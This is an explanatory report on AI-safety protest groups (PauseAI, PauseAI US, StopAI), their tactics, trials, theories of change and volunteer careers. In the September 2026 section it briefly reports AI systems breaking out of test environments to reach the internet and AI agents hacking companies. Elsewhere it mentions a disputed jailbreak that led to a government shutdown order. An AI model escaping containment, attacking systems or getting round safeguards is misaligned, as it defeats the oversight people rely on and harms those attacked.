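# Protest and grassroots activism as a career path in AI safety

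## The groups a person can join, and what each one does

Since 2023, a small number of people have made it their work, paid or unpaid, to organise public opposition to frontier AI. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and companies' efforts to build stronger ones. These activists hold demonstrations, lobby politicians, train volunteers and occasionally go to jail. Most belong to one of three groups: PauseAI, an international network that began in the Netherlands; PauseAI US, a legally separate American organisation; and StopAI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that deliberately breaks the law.

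Protesters mainly fear existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Connor Leahy, who runs the American arm of the campaign group ControlAI, gave the usual argument in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. He said that engineers train modern AI systems on masses of data instead of writing them line by line, and nobody really understands the result. The leading companies want to build superintelligence, meaning autonomous systems that outdo people at every task, including military and political strategy. Because anyone can copy software, one such system would soon become millions, and people would have no way to control them. Marchers in London gave a shorter version to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. In its *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The risk of human extinction"), a 33-year-old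 named Chris said that a system without human values might wipe out human life while seeking more power. Some protesters also have more immediate worries. A freelance writer who spoke to Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, had already lost work to ChatGPT, though she said the larger dangers were her main reason for coming. Experts disagree about those dangers. Gordon noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, take the extinction risk seriously, while the third, Yann LeCun, thinks people are exploiting fear of the technology.

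People who share the fear differ over how to act on it. An insider strategy means working with decision makers by briefing them, drafting policy or advising companies. Much of the AI safety community (the researchers, policy staff, funders and forum writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI) works this way. An outsider strategy means changing the political pressure on decision makers, so that they have a reason to act even if experts haven't persuaded them. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* classes ControlAI as an insider group, since it holds no demonstrations and has concentrated on getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement about extinction risk. PauseAI and StopAI are outsider groups. The two strategies overlap in practice, because much of PauseAI's work consists of volunteers asking to meet their own representatives, though these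 volunteers rely on their numbers and votes rather than on expertise.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The name comes from a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk.

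PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause the building of more capable general-purpose AI until someone can show that it is safe. Under PauseAI UK's proposal, a new international agency would decide when developers may continue. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would give smaller powers something to bargain with. Governments could enforce the agreement because so few companies make the chips that frontier AI needs. The pause would leave most of today's AI alone, and several PauseAI members objected to the label "anti-AI" in comments on Transformer's guide. Transformer then added a clarification.

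PauseAI is becoming a federation in which national chapters, including those in Britain, France and Germany, are separate legal entities and raise their own money. A central body, PauseAI Global, gives new chapters their first funding and coordinates campaigns across borders. The British chapter was previously a division of PauseAI Global. PauseAI lists organisers in a dozen countries besides the United States, including Nigeria, Kenya, Serbia and Canada. Maxime Fournes is now chief executive of PauseAI Global, and Meindertsma chairs its three-person board. The handover is probably fairly recent, since Transformer still described Meindertsma as the leader of the international group in November 2025.

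PauseAI keeps its tactics legal and has often timed demonstrations to international AI summits. It protested at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries just before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and again for the French summit of February 2025, when organisers in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined in. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and held PauseCon, its first training event, for about 60 volunteers. In August the British chapter published an open letter making the same accusation, signed by more than 60 UK politicians. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, directs that chapter, which aims for a measured tone and welcomes people who have never protested before because it thinks they look more like the general public.

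### PauseAI US

Before taking up this work, Holly Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard and then worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she describes a duty to protect sentient creatures and says that after the open letter of 2023 she saw an approach that nobody was trying. She had a background in the AI safety community and in effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of that community's funding, but has since become increasingly critical of both.

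She founded PauseAI US and remains its executive director. The group wants a treaty to pause frontier AI development until representative oversight is in place and development can continue safely. A technical proof of safety would not be enough to end the pause. PauseAI also makes democratic control of frontier AI a condition, so a volunteer would notice little difference between the two groups' demands.

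PauseAI US is legally independent of PauseAI, answers to its own leadership and works with the PauseAI chapters only informally. Someone who gives time or money to one organisation is therefore not giving it to the other. The separation is easy to miss because PauseAI still lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. Elmore had to explain the separation to reporters in April 2026, after it emerged that a man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted on PauseAI's public chat server.

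Its tactics are public education, local organising and lobbying, and it rules out breaking the law. That same week in April, it was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. Elmore calls this "democratic change through democratic means". She told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and keeps tight control of its message.

### StopAI and the OpenAI blockades

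That last rule led to the third group. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to practise civil disobedience, openly breaking a law without violence, and accepting arrest, to press a cause. PauseAI's leaders refused. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded StopAI in 2024. Reichstadter already had a long record of this kind of protest. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in April 2022. That June, after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, where he said in a video that civil resistance works.

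StopAI wants a permanent international ban. Kirchner's reason, given in an interview with KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, is that nobody can prove something smarter than people will stay safe forever and never come to want something that leads to human extinction. This differs from PauseAI's demand for a pause, which would end once someone can show that the next system is safe. If Kirchner is right, no test could ever show that, and any temporary halt is a mistake. Reporters have described the ban as covering all AI development, but at public events the group has concentrated on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of tasks) and superintelligence.

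Members have said they block doors to stop AI development and to attract attention, and the facts fit the second reason better. In February 2025, Kirchner said through a bullhorn outside OpenAI's headquarters that protesters would put their bodies on the line to prevent the company from building such a system. But it was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have delayed any research. Reichstadter credited the blockades with getting notice around the world. The defendants freely admitted what they had done, and they took minor charges to trial so that a jury would have to hear about extinction.

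StopAI is a loose group, and most of its members once shared a house in West Oakland. It has also targeted apparent allies, interrupting a speaker at an effective altruism conference and an event with Bengio. Five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore, now run it. In April 2026 the group said it had removed both founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, in 2025. Kirchner's departure followed an alleged assault on a colleague, and he has been missing since late 2025. Reichstadter's departure is less clear, because Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes him as currently affiliated, and he spoke at the group's press conference on the day the trial opened.

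The trial resulted from a series of blockades between October 2024 and February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of the last one, on 22 February 2025. Protesters ran a chain across the front door, locked it with a large padlock and sat down in front. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, police cited them and cut the chain.

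The three defendants were Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. They planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In principle, this would turn a trespass case into an argument about whether AI threatens human life. They wanted Altman as a witness to support this argument, and in November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. This made national news, but the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it, which depended on the judge allowing the necessity defence.

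Kaufmyn went to trial without the other defendants. Kirchner had missed a hearing on 21 November, and the judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. Two weeks later police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking an order to stay away, and the county jail held him without bond.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI for years, testified as an expert witness for the defence. The jury still convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, the jurors were not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. That is narrower than finding the fear baseless, since a juror could believe all of Russell's testimony and still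 doubt that chaining an empty office on a Saturday, with a public pavement a few feet away, prevented anything.

The sentence was light, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business interference count on First Amendment grounds. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail but would serve seven, because each day served counts as two. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She must also stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, though her lawyer planned to challenge that order. She began the sentence on 14 August 2026, aged 69. She seems to be the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI development. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail awaiting trial.

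Neither founder's case had reached a jury when Kaufmyn was sentenced. Gazetteer SF called her the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, although police had arrested several members since 2024. When her trial opened, Reichstadter was out of jail and Kirchner was still missing.

The case had mixed results as publicity. Kaufmyn spoke from jail to a national audience on Democracy Now!, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend the pre-trial press conference after being invited by email, and about 20 supporters came to each of the two events it covered. StopAI has since begun to shift its focus from the companies to City Hall. Kaufmyn said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

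### How many people turn up

PauseAI draws larger crowds, and attendance figures are available for several of its London protests. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organiser attended the British chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. Gordon counted about 20 people outside a government department in May 2024. In February 2026, around 300 marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* independently reported "hundreds" at what appears to be the same march.

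The latest count, for the march of 21 November 2026, is the least certain. Anadolu reported "hundreds", while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, gave about 1,000, apparently based on PauseAI's own claim.

PauseAI UK says that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. Nearly nine months passed between the two marches of 2026, so the rule predicts

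300 × 2^(8.8/7) ≈ 720 people.

An attendance of "hundreds" could mean the claim was right or badly wrong. If 1,000 people came, attendance was doubling every five months and the claim was too modest. If 500 came, the doubling time was about a year, and if 400 came, it was closer to two years. The earlier figures don't settle it either. Growth from 20 people in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026 implies a doubling every five and a half months, but those counts come from two quite different events.

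The starting point may also be too high, because PauseAI organised the February march jointly with Pull The Plug and says each group supplied half the marchers. Anadolu named only PauseAI UK as organiser in November. If the baseline should be PauseAI's own 150 marchers, the rule predicts about 360 people in November, and a crowd in the middle hundreds would comfortably exceed that.

The counts show that PauseAI UK, which brought out two people three years ago, can now bring out hundreds. They don't show whether turnout grew steadily or in a single jump. An obvious time for a jump was September 2026, when AI risk was suddenly all over the news. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with the campaign within days, but even on the highest estimate, about 1,000 marched two months later. Some of the new supporters no doubt live far from London, but signing up is evidently much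 easier than marching. The counts also don't measure whether any politician changed course.

### Newer groups

Pull The Plug's priorities differ from those of its partner in the February march. It focuses on the harms AI already causes and wants the government to control the industry and the growth of data centres, using rules that the companies haven't designed themselves. On 5 December 2026, it and the environmental group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street. In San Francisco, StopAI joined a protest in March 2026 under the name Stop the AI Race. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke in support of Kaufmyn on the morning of her trial, founded Evitable, a non-profit that aims to inform and organise the public about AI's risks to society as a whole. Sizemore describes Evitable as loosely affiliated with StopAI.

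## How public pressure is supposed to work, and how to judge whether it does

A theory of change is a group's step-by-step account of how its actions will lead to the result it wants. In PauseAI's version, organisers turn people who worry privately about AI into a constituency, an organised group of voters that politicians can see and count. Representatives hear from these voters and can then act on AI without too much political risk. Once this is true in enough countries, their governments can agree on a treaty.

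*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an essay by PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes, explains the chain with a story. A policy expert from ControlAI briefs a Member of the European Parliament. The briefing is excellent and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing. Acting would use up her political capital and annoy an industry that her own government is courting, and she would look foolish if the danger came to nothing. She also thinks that if AI mattered that much, her voters would be writing to her about it. If they had been writing for six months, the expert's argument would be no better, but she would have something to gain by acting on it.

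The story has a real but limited basis. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. In the essay's summary, an MEP, apparently the same one, says she could not act without that support, which is a stronger claim. Asking activists to come back with more people can also be a polite way of putting them off.

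Voters alone wouldn't produce a treaty. PauseAI thinks a treaty would also require agreement among experts and officials that a pause is the responsible course, and a technical plan for enforcing the pause. PauseAI mostly leaves that work to researchers and policy organisations.

### Turning worry into a constituency

Organisers can draw on widespread public concern about AI. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. At a PauseAI Australia volunteer's first meeting with a politician's office, a staff member said no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer knew the polls and found that hard to believe, but later concluded that most worried people don't contact anyone.

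PauseAI trains organisers who then train others, and it recruits through people's friends and colleagues. This approach draws partly on Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before. By that reasoning, a local group is more likely than a mailing list to get supporters to take part.

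The people who join may want something else, though. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of new members care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. An attendee of the February 2026 London march wrote that PauseAI's speaker there didn't mention extinction. The attendee also disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that people at the assembly afterwards came to support a pause on their own. The organisers had chosen that demand before the march, and the discussion tables mostly produced lists of concerns.

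PauseAI's safeguards against this kind of drift include a charter that every chapter must accept, a brand licence that the central body can revoke, and a rule that local groups pass press enquiries upwards. These give it some control over what chapters publish, but not over why a crowd came or what a politician concludes from it. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, offered a better defence, arguing that a mass movement about AI is coming anyway and that without PauseAI it would be about jobs, copyright or some other risk. The London demonstration of 5 December, which Mills reports was called the March Against The Machines, supports this because other groups organised it, with other demands.

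### Making it worth a politician's while

da Rui and Fournes don't expect politicians to be impressed by the prose in constituents' letters. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements register with leaders through a combination of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Protests are meant to show how large and serious the constituency is, and briefers can supply the arguments.

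PauseAI's methods fit this theory only partly. A letter is supposed to count because someone took the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. But PauseAI's lobbying tool, Activoice, lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. A campaign around the 2026 AI summit in India produced thousands of emails across fourteen countries, which may mean only a few hundred in each. Wiblin says representatives take personal, effortful contact very seriously. If so, the meetings that PauseAI's volunteers hold with politicians probably matter far more than the emails.

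Governments also sometimes act on AI when no voters have asked them to. The CeSIA commenter gave the example of the "Fable ban" in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models three days after launch. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the order concerned a disputed jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Montti (2026), in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*, reported that it was legally an export control directive. The commenter could see no public campaign behind the order and no gain in reputation for the officials involved.

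Fournes replied that policymakers do sometimes act without a constituency. He argued that officials may have their own reasons for a one-off ban, but a lasting international pause would constrain both a powerful industry and a government that wants to stay ahead, so they need pressure from elsewhere. A ban without public support is also easy to undo, and the White House restored access to both models less than three weeks later, after a cyber review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

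The quick reversal supports Fournes's point about durability. But the episode also showed that a few officials could shut down two frontier models in days, and nobody has shown that voters can do anything comparable. The commenter suspected that anyone in the AI safety community with White House contacts has much more leverage than a movement. Fournes answered that the industry has already spent heavily on influencing the people at the top, while the layers below them are neglected.

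### What studies of other protests have found

Protests tend to be biggest where a cause is already popular, so a good election result after a big march is weak evidence that the march helped. Andreas Madestam and colleagues got round this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it didn't. They studied 15 April 2009, when supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain reduced turnout in some places, regardless of local politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. PauseAI hopes for something similar but, unlike the Tea Party, it has no major party ready to take up its demands.

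A broader study is much less encouraging. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the environment. It compared the country before and after each wave, and places with more protest against places with less, using data on online activity, surveys, election results and politicians' behaviour. The protests caused a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on everything else. Another version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Pons and Gethin, 2024), describes the effects on opinion and voting as "precise null effects". This means the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects, which is a stronger result than failing to find any.

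The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death, which increased support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that protests that break the rules have more impact than orderly ones. One wave is weak evidence for that, especially since its size and the killing that provoked it were so unusual.

The findings on politicians matter most for PauseAI, which marches mainly to impress politicians rather than to convert the public. They may not apply directly, because Americans had long ago taken sides on many of the subjects in the study, while opinion on AI is still changing. Comparing the weeks before and after a march would also miss the slow growth of local groups. But AI protests are far smaller than the protests studied, so there is less reason to expect any effect from the marches themselves.

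Reviews of the wider research don't settle whether protests work. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* found moderate evidence that protest affects opinion and voting, but mixed evidence on policy, where results depended heavily on context. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) reviewed only the highest-quality research, looking for natural experiments like the rainfall study. Dickens gave a 90% chance that protests work in certain contexts, but was unsure how far the results generalise. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and openly hoped to find that protests work.

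Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI protests. There have been few, and most drew no more than a few hundred people, so any effect might be hard to measure.

### Getting from one country to a treaty

A successful national campaign may matter less outside the countries where companies build frontier AI, which are mainly the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US runs the American campaign separately. One reader who liked PauseAI's strategy gave location as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if it starts with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but said they had no evidence for the figure.

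Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, and that a proposal from a less powerful country wouldn't look like surrender to either side. Wiblin also thinks a middle power could take the first step, for instance by declaring AI companies' efforts to build self-improving systems a national emergency. These routes are plausible but untested. The objection matters more to a donor, who can choose which country to fund, than to a maths teacher in Australia, who can't easily lobby the US Congress.

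The chain may also leave out easier routes to a treaty. da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries reached an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They think AI is different because the incentives to continue developing it are much greater. They are probably right, but those incentives also make a treaty harder to get even with a strong constituency.

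### Who might take the movement over

If the movement creates a lot of political will, a more experienced group could use it for something else. A commenter relayed this worry from a group chat that was generally hostile to stopping AI research. Regulation passed in the movement's name might entrench the leading AI companies, or restrain American companies and leave China as the sole leader. The example from the chat was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American railway regulator that critics say ended up serving the railways.

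Another reader pointed out that the same thing could happen to any attempt at regulation, including one that insiders negotiate quietly. The first commenter replied that private efforts have some natural protection that a public movement lacks. Neither thought the danger was a good reason to give up on advocacy.

PauseAI's main defence is its single, precise demand, which should let members tell if someone replaces a pause with a voluntary industry scheme. It also relies on experienced members to spot problems. When one volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, an organiser from another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned within minutes that companies had used similar schemes for greenwashing. This is encouraging, but bills are long, and a movement that leaves policy drafting to other organisations will depend on them to notice when a clause has changed.

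### Elmore's case for asking plainly

In 2023 Holly Elmore argued for public advocacy on the grounds that openly asking for an indefinite global pause would widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can safely support. Her argument doesn't depend on winning a treaty, because licensing or compulsory safety testing looks moderate next to a pause. This is a version of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones.

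She also wanted to shift the burden of proof. People who call for better safety research accept that AI development will continue unless someone shows it is dangerous, whereas people who demand a pause want it to stop until companies show that their systems are safe. Public pressure could even help insiders, such as organisations that test AI models. These organisations depend on companies for access, but under enough pressure the companies might be eager to invite them in.

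Critics told Elmore that the demand was too vague. She answered that legislatures write the details anyway, and that advocates only need to show what the public wants a law to achieve. This is sensible, but lobbyists can also do the most damage in the details.

Elmore herself thought the biggest risk was partisanship. She imagined Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents rejecting the idea overnight. She expected AI to become a political issue whatever activists did, and thought a broad coalition was the best protection. So far her fear hasn't come true. In September 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk from AI "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation for a pause.

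### The September 2026 surge

Both senators' positions came up in coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced on 8 September. He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His post got more than 100 million views within days.

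Other researchers had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Sharma resigned in the same month as PauseAI's big London march, and the two together drew far less reaction than Coxon did.

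Several things had changed by September. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. AI agents had been hacking companies, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that systems at Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their test environments and reached the internet. Lichtenberg gives the most weight to Americans' growing hostility to data centres. Polls first found majority opposition to them in February and March, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. Chance may have played a part too. People tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, even if it is false, so one post can set off a cascade where an almost identical one didn't.

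Lichtenberg doesn't list AI safety protests among the causes. The list is a journalist's interpretation based mainly on timing, but PauseAI UK's own director, Joseph Miller, broadly agrees. He told Foot that the campaign had grown steadily for three years and then everything changed in a week, when Coxon spoke out and "suddenly the message clicks". There is little sign that PauseAI caused the surge in attention, which evidently brought people to the group.

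If Lichtenberg is right about data centres, grassroots pressure did help, but much of it came from people worried about their electricity bills. PauseAI deliberately distances itself from general anti-AI sentiment, which may protect its reputation but also separates it from people who had already shown they could stop something.

September is a better test of da Rui and Fournes's claim, made a few months earlier, that a sudden crisis can make political change possible, but only for a movement that is already built and ready. PauseAI existed when the crisis came, and tens of thousands of people in Britain signed up within days. Before then, about 200 people a month had been applying to volunteer across the federation. At that rate, reaching 20,000 would take more than eight years, though volunteering is a bigger commitment than signing up, and few of the newcomers marched that November.

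Politicians didn't wait for the movement to act. Cruz responded within about 48 hours. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by 12 September more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. PauseAI protested at Downing Street several days later. Earlier campaigning may still have helped, since ControlAI and PauseAI UK had both already collected politicians' signatures.

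PauseAI could reply that passing a law once the news moves on is much harder than making a statement in a crisis. That is reasonable, but it leaves the claim hard to disprove. If nothing comes of September, PauseAI can say it lacked the money to be ready. A fairer test would compare countries to see whether politicians did more in the following year where PauseAI had strong chapters than where it had none.

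### Decisions that followed protest

Activists can point to a few decisions that went their way. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and PauseAI notes that its volunteers "and others" had contacted their senators. PauseAI had just over 600 members worldwide at about that time, so its volunteers are unlikely to have decided such a lopsided vote.

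The Google DeepMind case is more promising. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, which became public through the same magazine article that covered PauseAI UK's open letter. The letter asked for better conduct on safety testing, and a couple of months later the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. But the institute had its own reasons to press for access, and no one at Google has publicly credited the campaign.

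Attempts to make a company stop altogether have been less successful. A hunger strike failed to make Anthropic pause, and Futurism reported that nearly 200 people gathered outside its headquarters in March 2026 to call for a pause again.

Governments have done more since September, but their decisions can't be traced to protest either. On the day of PauseAI's Downing Street demonstration, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government should heed the warnings of people "at the forefront" of developing AI, evidently meaning researchers rather than the protesters at the gates. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government task force, commissioned a report on AI risk and began setting up a system for reporting incidents. Political action committees concerned with AI safety were another source of pressure that month, having become major funders in the midterm elections (Hashim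 and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If Congress becomes more willing to regulate AI, the cause could be campaign money rather than constituents' letters.

PauseAI could test whether hearing from constituents changes what politicians do, because its chapters already choose which politicians their supporters contact. A chapter could list representatives who haven't taken a position, pick half at random, and ask volunteers to concentrate on contacting those. If that half later signed more statements or asked more parliamentary questions about AI than the other half, PauseAI would have direct evidence that the contact made a difference.

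## The jobs, the daily work and the money

Almost everyone in these groups starts as an unpaid volunteer, and most stay unpaid. PauseAI's *Get Involved* sorts first tasks by how long they take. A newcomer with an hour can email a representative or talk to a friend about AI. Someone with a few hours can phone a legislator's office using a list of talking points, and someone with a day can attend a protest. People who want to do more join PauseAI's Discord server and an online call for new members, then find their national or local chapter. Those who want to go "all in" can apply for a small grant, a stipend or one of the few paid posts.

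One software developer, who commented on da Rui and Fournes's essay, went from newcomer to full-time volunteer in about two months. He had learned about the risk from podcasts, and in January 2026 a video of a PauseCon talk persuaded him to act. He joined the Discord server, went to online meetups and in February travelled to PauseCon in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his worry. In March he quit his job. He didn't think he could do AI safety research, and he doubted he could earn enough to donate much because he believed AI was replacing software developers. If he is right about AI replacing developers, he gave up less by quitting but may find it harder to go back.

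At PauseAI's first training event, the London PauseCon, experts taught volunteers about advocacy, organising and the technical side of AI governance, and the volunteers practised by handing out flyers and holding a protest. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who attended, then started and funded the next one. About 80 people from fifteen countries came, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium and begun exploring whether lawyers could sue governments for negligence over AI risk. People who travel long distances for a weekend of workshops are already keen, so the training only partly explains what they did afterwards.

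The next step is often to lead a local group. Da Rui and Fournes describe the German chapter's routine for this. Once a likely leader appears, a full-time volunteer who looks after local groups helps plan the first event, travels to the city, and helps with the flyers and online publicity. The new group then joins a monthly call and reports its results against a shared set of measures. The national chapter suggests topics for meetings and tries to make sure the group survives if its leader leaves. Some early groups folded because one or two people got busy or moved away.

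### A first email and a first meeting

A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, who works in IT automation, learned to lobby with very little help. Their first email to a politician took about six hours to write. At the first meeting, a staffer opened by saying that frontier AI wasn't the MP's department and that the MP could do nothing about it. The co-founder had little material to draw on and later called their own performance "woeful". They left demoralised, wondering why the office had agreed to meet at all.

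The chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies they get. It tells volunteers that contacting the MP at all matters more than polishing the message. An experienced volunteer can join someone's first meeting or discuss it with them afterwards, and anyone who doesn't feel up to a meeting can have somebody else go.

Sample emails should save newcomers most of those six hours, but they don't help with a politician who says AI is someone else's job. In *AI safety advocacy*, a career review published by the non-profit 80,000 Hours in May 2026, one expert says advocates must be "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". An MP with no responsibility for AI can still write to the minister or ask a question in parliament. An experienced companion would probably know to ask for something like that.

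Sending a substitute is a weaker solution. A volunteer in Tasmania wrote one letter to a politician and was offered a meeting, then asked one of the chapter's founders to attend instead. The politician still learned that a constituent cared enough to write. But PauseAI's theory of change relies on politicians hearing from their own voters, so a stranger who knows the subject better may be less useful than a nervous local.

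### What organisers do all day

According to 80,000 Hours, an organising director recruits and manages volunteers, plans protests and phone-in campaigns, and builds the email lists and local chapters that support them. A communications specialist turns research and policy positions into messages for journalists, lawmakers and the public. At PauseAI, the communications director also handles the most important press enquiries from the chapters. Some of this work has to be done quickly. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, PauseAI sent its volunteers a briefing, which many said helped them understand the news and explain it to others.

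A chapter lead is supposed to teach others to do the work and help the best of them become leaders. In Germany, two co-leads divide the job. One is the main lobbyist and works closely with ControlAI. The other takes difficult press and policy questions from local groups and passes some on to PauseAI Global. Their chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

A lot of the work is administration. Until December 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, with different members attending each meeting. The executives who replaced them wrote a charter, moved decisions from a sprawling chat server into a database, and began setting up a system to log contacts with politicians and their replies. Someone who enjoys marches but dislikes administrative work would probably be happier as a volunteer.

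PauseAI US has three employees: Elmore, Felix de Simone and Alvaro Cuba, who runs fundraising. One staff member said their top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. PauseAI US has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, so volunteers must do nearly all the local work.

### What the numbers measure

PauseAI US also reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. Spread evenly across the 535 members of Congress, those calls and emails would come to about nine per member. PauseAI could not track participation until it introduced its email tool, Activoice. Its French chapter has since estimated that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails in a campaign about AI and jobs.

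These figures measure effort. An email counts when someone sends it, even if nobody reads it, and the Australian volunteer's miserable first meeting would count the same as one that changed a politician's mind. The number of volunteers who go on to lead shows whether the training works, and PauseAI France is doing well on that measure, with ten new local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. But an organisation could become very good at training organisers without changing any votes.

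Politicians' actions are more informative. PauseAI UK proposed the debate on AI safety held in Westminster Hall, part of the UK Parliament, in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches. After PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on developing the most capable systems. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference for his suggestion. Both cases show that the group has access to politicians, but they are weaker evidence that it persuades them, since an MP who accepts a draft speech probably agrees with it already, and Benifei's suggestion has no legal force.

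### Who gets hired

80,000 Hours recommends advocacy as a career to people who are an especially good fit. They should be able to predict how an audience will react, cope with hostility and accept small gains. People who dislike adjusting their message for listeners who disagree probably won't enjoy it. That description suits a lobbyist negotiating over a bill better than an organiser whose group has one fixed demand, although the organiser also has to cope with hostility.

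The review ranks experience working for a legislator or government official first, followed by public relations or communications. Campaigning on other issues, such as animal welfare, also teaches useful skills. Deep technical knowledge matters less than some applicants expect. One expert said the field urgently needs people who know how to get media coverage and attract attention online.

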